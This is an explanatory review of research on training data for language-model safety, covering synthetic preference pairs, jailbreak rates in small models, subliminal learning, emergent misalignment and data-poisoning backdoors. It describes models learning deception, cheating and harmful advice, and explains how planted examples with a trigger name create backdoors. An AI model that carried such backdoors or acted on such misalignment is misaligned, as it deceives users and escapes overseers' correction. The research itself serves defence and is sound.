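Preference pairs for safety need a harmful response to reject, and commercial models usually refuse to write one. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Safer-Instruct*, avoided this problem by starting with harmful text that people had already written. Their method resembles instruction backtranslation, except that the existing text becomes the rejected response:

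1. Train LLaMA 7B in reverse on conversations with ChatGPT, so that it predicts a prompt from a response.
2. Run it on existing hate speech, sexual content, and posts about self-harm and illegal activities to produce a prompt for each text.
3. Have GPT-4 discard prompts that are safe to answer.
4. Use GPT-4's answer as the chosen response, after GPT-4 has checked it for safety, or use a fixed one-sentence refusal.

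The process turned 22,217 texts into 10,254 pairs, a yield of about 46%. One of the researchers checked 200 pairs and found 96% fully valid.

They then trained a 7B Alpaca model with SFT and DPO on 9,000 pairs. Half of these pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests. In them, the chosen response was Alpaca's answer, and the rejected one was a response to a harmful prompt, usually a refusal. This applies the idea of contrasting examples to preference data.

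The comparison models were the original Alpaca, Alpaca trained on Anthropic's human-labelled pairs, Beaver (an Alpaca model trained on another human-labelled safety dataset) and GPT-4, which also judged whether each answer was safe. The first column of results averages three sets of 300 prompts, and the second leaves out the set made with Safer-Instruct.

| Model | Safe answers, all three sets | Safe answers, two outside sets |
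|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 39.6% | 50.5% |
| Beaver | 69.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca with Anthropic's pairs | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Alpaca with Safer-Instruct, answers by GPT-4 | 85.9% | 92.4% |
| Alpaca with Safer-Instruct, fixed refusal | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.3% | 99.7% |

Most of the lead over Beaver comes from Safer-Instruct's own prompts, and it shrinks from about 25 points to 2 on the other two sets. The synthetic pairs therefore matched human-labelled data but did not clearly surpass it, which is still useful given the cost of human labels.

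The fixed refusal did better than GPT-4's more varied answers, perhaps because GPT-4 sometimes partly answered harmful prompts. But a model can get a high safety score by refusing out of habit, without good judgement. Shi and colleagues found no loss on MT-Bench, where the model scored 4.63, compared with 4.43 for Alpaca. However, MT-Bench contains ordinary requests, so it is a weak test for over-refusal.

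### Preference pairs from one model or several

With Safer-Instruct, the chosen and rejected responses always come from different sources. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) tested whether mixing sources in this way harms safety. They gave six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same SFT, including 50,000 safety examples, and then applied DPO to preference pairs built in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts. The table shows how often the models gave fully harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o, to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, averaged over the six models.

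| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Student's | 57% |
| Larger open model's | Student's | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 54% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% |
| Human-labelled pairs from the dataset | Human-labelled pairs from the dataset | 26% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% |
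| Student's best | Student's worst | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. In a separate experiment with general prompts, all seven designs averaged 56–57% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. These tests were mostly multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of whether chat ability was also unaffected.

The paper attributes this to the student learning surface differences between the sources of the two responses, as it can with pairs labelled by model size. The training loss on pairs of GPT-4o and student responses fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly. Students were safest when the classifier did moderately well. When it did very badly, the pairs probably had too few consistent differences for the student to learn from.

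The researchers could not identify the surface differences responsible. With Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate for human-chosen over student responses was 51%. It was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they cleaned up formatting, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

The largest gap in the table may have another explanation. The three worst designs labeled each response by its source. After training on 50,000 safety examples, the students probably produced many good refusals, but these designs marked all of the students' answers as rejected, so DPO would have made refusals less likely. The designs that used a reward model avoided this problem, and among them the penalty for using several models was 8 to 14 points instead of about 40.

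Safer-Instruct also shows that training on easily separated pairs can work. Its pairs must have been very easy to tell apart, especially with a fixed refusal, but in half of them the rejected response was a refusal-like answer to a harmless request, so sounding like a refusal wasn't enough to make a response the chosen one.

The results also depend on how successful attacks are counted. *More is Less* also reports a keyword measure, which counts an answer as harmful if it lacks a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against students trained on pairs from all 11 models, the lowest rate, and 54% of the time against students trained only on pairs from their own responses. The latter evidently often answered without openly refusing, but GPT-4o seldom rated their answers fully harmful.

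### Fine-tuning data from one model or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found what looks like the opposite result for SFT. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Dolly prompts with answers from one of three sources: the same model, a mixture of four small models, or the people who wrote Dolly. They then tested the three fine-tuned models and the original on harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and, separately, for quality. They call scores of at least 4 on both the "danger zone", because a fluent harmful answer is easier to act on than an incoherent one.

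About 39.4% of all the answers were both usable and harmful, and the student trained on a single model's answers produced 36.3% of those. If each of the four models answered the same number of prompts, about 57% of that student's answers were both usable and harmful. Students trained on human answers also gave many harmful responses, but more of those were low quality.

The pattern changed with larger models. For a 70-billion-parameter student, data from a single source model became less risky as that model grew from small to medium, while data from several source models became more risky as those models grew. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that data from several large models may contain conflicting signals about when to refuse. They acknowledge that their mixtures also differ in style and safety training, so diversity itself may not be the cause.

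In both studies the single source was the student itself, but its own text gave the safest result in one and the most dangerous in the other. These results are compatible because the data served different purposes. The pairs in *More is Less* came from safety-related prompts, and a reward model selected the safer of the student's responses, which gave the student examples of how to handle harmful requests. The Dolly prompts were ordinary requests, so the answers contained few refusals, regardless of who wrote them. That experiment measured how much of an existing safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues also studied.

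The training methods, starting models and attacks also differed, and Schaffelder and Gatt did not test whether their findings apply to DPO. A fair comparison would train one student by both methods on the same prompts and vary only the sources. Until someone does that, neither study justifies a general rule about how many models should write the data, which probably matters less than what the student learns from the data about harmful requests.

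### Safety pairs in several languages

Most safety data is in English. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) generated preference pairs in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They started from 100 harmful prompts per language, written by native speakers, and had a large multilingual model write variations. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The resulting 5,457 safety examples made up 15% of the main training mixture, and the rest was translated general-purpose data.

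An 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model gave 57% fewer harmful answers after SFT on the chosen responses and 55% fewer after SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4 also rated its general answers better than the original model's in 67% of comparisons after SFT and 71% after both stages. The model trained with DPO alone was less safe and won only 48% of the general comparisons.

The improvement varied by language. On prompts written by native speakers, harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but by only 32% in French, where harm that depends on local culture or history increased. Surprisingly, training only on examples of local harm reduced widely recognised harm by 78%, compared with 66% for training on examples of widely recognised harm.

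Native speakers also found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did. They rated 56.7% of the original model's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% as harmful. After SFT and DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. The harmful share fell by a similar proportion in both sets of ratings (46% and 53%), but a developer who relied on GPT-4 would greatly underestimate how much harm remained.

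### How released small models perform

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 chat models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked directly and through 11 kinds of attack. They later added newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On average over all the methods, 61% of the models gave harmful answers more than 40% of the time. When asked directly, 37% gave harmful answers more than half the time. An earlier study, *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), also found that most small models were highly susceptible to jailbreaks.

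Model size correlated only weakly with the average attack success rate (0.11, not statistically significant). Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B both averaged about 41%, while Llama 3.2 1B averaged 29% and SmolLM2 1.7B averaged 53%. Models trained on more text resisted direct requests better but had no advantage against more advanced attacks. Like other comparisons of finished models, this one can't isolate the effect of the training data.

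Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence about preference training. Models trained with SFT alone were usually more resistant than versions also trained with DPO. For MiniCPM 2B, direct harmful requests succeeded 19% of the time after SFT and 46% after DPO. Tülu 3's safety score also fell during DPO. General preference pairs mostly reward helpfulness, so they may weaken refusals as ordinary instruction data does, unless they also include harmful requests.

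Some very small models resisted elaborate attacks only because they couldn't follow them. The two MobiLlama models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 53% and 64% of direct requests but to under 10% of requests that built up over several turns. Large models are known to be vulnerable to harmful requests in languages with little training data, but these requests rarely worked on small models because the models understood those languages poorly. Adding instruction-following or multilingual training data could remove this accidental protection, so developers who add such data should repeat their safety tests in the same formats and languages.

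## Properties that pass from data to model unnoticed

Ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals even when it contains nothing harmful. A student model can learn other properties that are not visible in any single record, so a filter that scores records one at a time will miss them.

Suppose a teacher writes lists of ten random digits and picks 7 slightly too often, 12% of the time instead of 10%. The average list then has 1.2 sevens instead of 1.0, too small a difference to notice. Across 10,000 lists there are about 12,000 sevens instead of 10,000, far more than chance would produce. Checking each list separately misses the pattern, but a student trained on all of them can learn it. A bias toward 7 would be harmless, but surprisingly, a student can also acquire unrelated traits along with such patterns.

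### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues used a system message to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it write number sequences. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

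Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose can carry a preference too. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, once with a system message about loving a particular animal and once, as a control, without a system message. An LLM judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed traces of the animal. Students trained on paraphrases written with the dolphin message chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control students did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins or eagles, the effects were about as large (18.1 and 12.8 points), so the preference didn't come from the meaning of the text.

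More consequential traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a 35B teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated Alpaca prompts. Training on those answers raised the original model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's own answers scored 26.6%. In another experiment, a 27B student trained on a cheating teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, compared with at most 7.3% for control students.

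### Why shared starting parameters matter

The mathematical argument concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters. Learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>. For some unrelated input, let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. One training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's, using squared error and a learning rate η, moves the student by

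$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced its loss on the trait, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

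For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, the trait is a higher *a*, and the unrelated output is 3*a* + *b*. The teacher's *a* has risen by 0.1, so its output is 0.3 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step towards that output raises the student's *a* by 0.1 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.09, which is most of the teacher's increase, even though the student saw no example of the trait.

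In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this result for image classifiers. The guarantee depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. If they don't, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between them, and a parameter that produces the trait in one model may do something else in the other.

The proof also covers only the student's first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured what happens afterwards in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned only to match three outputs unrelated to digits, on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly. The pull towards the teacher's skill was very weak but positive on 78% of steps. Removing it cut accuracy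 to 10%, the same as guessing.

### Teachers from other models

Dubiński and colleagues report that in the original experiments, the owl preference did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences can sometimes pass between different base models. They trained small base models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student.

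| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect between unrelated models was usually tiny, but one run in the third row gained 61 points. Simple frequencies, as in the example of the sevens, accounted for part of the effect. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, 40–92% of the same-model effect remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

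Traits passed between different models more easily through on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. The transfer is less hidden with this method, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when the text contains no animal names. Leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

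Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and on the system message, and that it disappeared when training updated all the parameters. One student trained with Qwen's default system message mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals with that message and 13% without it. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia 160M while updating all the parameters, so LoRA isn't always necessary. A developer can't yet tell from a dataset whether the effect will occur.

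### Emergent misalignment

Subliminal learning involves data that looks harmless, whereas emergent misalignment comes from data that is visibly bad in one narrow area and leads to bad behavior in others. The original study fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that two controls, secure code and insecure code presented as teaching material, did not produce the effect. The second control suggests that the apparent purpose of an answer matters as well as its content.

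Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result to synthetic advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make quick money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to detect and filter out.

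Turner and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Its frequency varies greatly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, with eight models and 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy, and excluded test prompts from the same field as the training data. They calculated each shift by dividing the rise in a behaviour's rate by the largest possible rise, so an increase from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25.

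| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Size did not predict the result well. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift rather than fine-tuning in general. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because its scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 6.7 points. Each combination had only one training run.

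The usual test, a set of eight open-ended questions, can miss the problem entirely. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on it on average, as did models trained on one set of bad maths answers, although the insecure code had increased discrimination and the maths answers had increased deception.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models of 14 to 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers most often on prompts whose vectors inside the model were close to those of the training data. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

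### Poisoned data

Someone can also plant bad examples deliberately, often to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the data, which is how developers often describe the risk. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and 100 were not, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

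Those main experiments were on pretraining, and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Smaller fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern. In another pretraining experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

Spot checks are unreliable when the number of bad examples stays constant as the dataset grows. If 250 of a million examples are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including any of them.

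Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a teacher model that always answered in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A Qwen3 8B student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

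The controls rule out the simplest explanations. Training on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps did not produce the effect. Removing the names eliminated it in all nine settings tested, and replacing the clean lists with Alpaca data also eliminated it. The result also doesn't depend on subliminal learning. With 600 poisoned examples built from 208 obsolete bird names in an 1838 book, adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8% to 72%.

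The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous, since the request for numbers and the name Michael always occur together. The student links German to the request, which ordinary chat prompts don't contain. Clean lists show that the request isn't the cause, which leaves the name. A simple regression model expresses this as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

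where *L* is the strength of the backdoor, *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. The model doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison worked alone in Gemma 3 4B.

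A dataset can therefore look harmless in a trial run but do harm in the final mixture. Jiao and Xiong's point that an example's value depends on the rest of the training set also applies to harm. Balcells Obeso and colleagues' *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) describes data that passed safety screening but still made a small model misaligned.

### What developers can do

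Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data came from and testing the teacher for unwanted traits. A useful record would name the model that wrote each example, its base model and any system message, so that a developer could later remove every example written by a faulty teacher. Many public datasets lack this information. It should stay out of the training text, because a tag that appears only on one teacher's examples could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, but have not tested this.

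Testing the teacher isn't enough by itself, because teachers with similar preferences can pass them on to very different degrees. In Tang and colleagues' distillation experiments, the degree depended on where the preference appeared in the teacher's training documents.

Choosing a teacher from another model family is a sensible precaution for fixed datasets, since transfer through text was usually much weaker between unrelated models. The evidence for on-policy distillation is less reassuring. Students also often learn better from a teacher in their own family. Using a teacher from another family does not protect against emergent misalignment or planted examples, which can affect the student regardless of the text's source.

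Testing the trained model covers all of these causes if the tests include the right prompts. The prompts should test several behaviours and include both ordinary requests and requests that use the formats, system messages and recurring names found in the training data. To help show whether the teacher's answers caused a change, a control student can be trained on the same prompts with answers from a teacher that lacks the suspected trait. The tested model has to be trained on the final data mixture, because results from models trained on parts of it may not carry over.

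Repairs need the same tests. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Clarke and colleagues cite work in which mixing in or adding harmless data suppressed bad behaviour on ordinary prompts and left it on prompts that resembled the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a similar limit for a method that combines several datasets. The method can stop a model from showing a subliminal trait but not from learning it.
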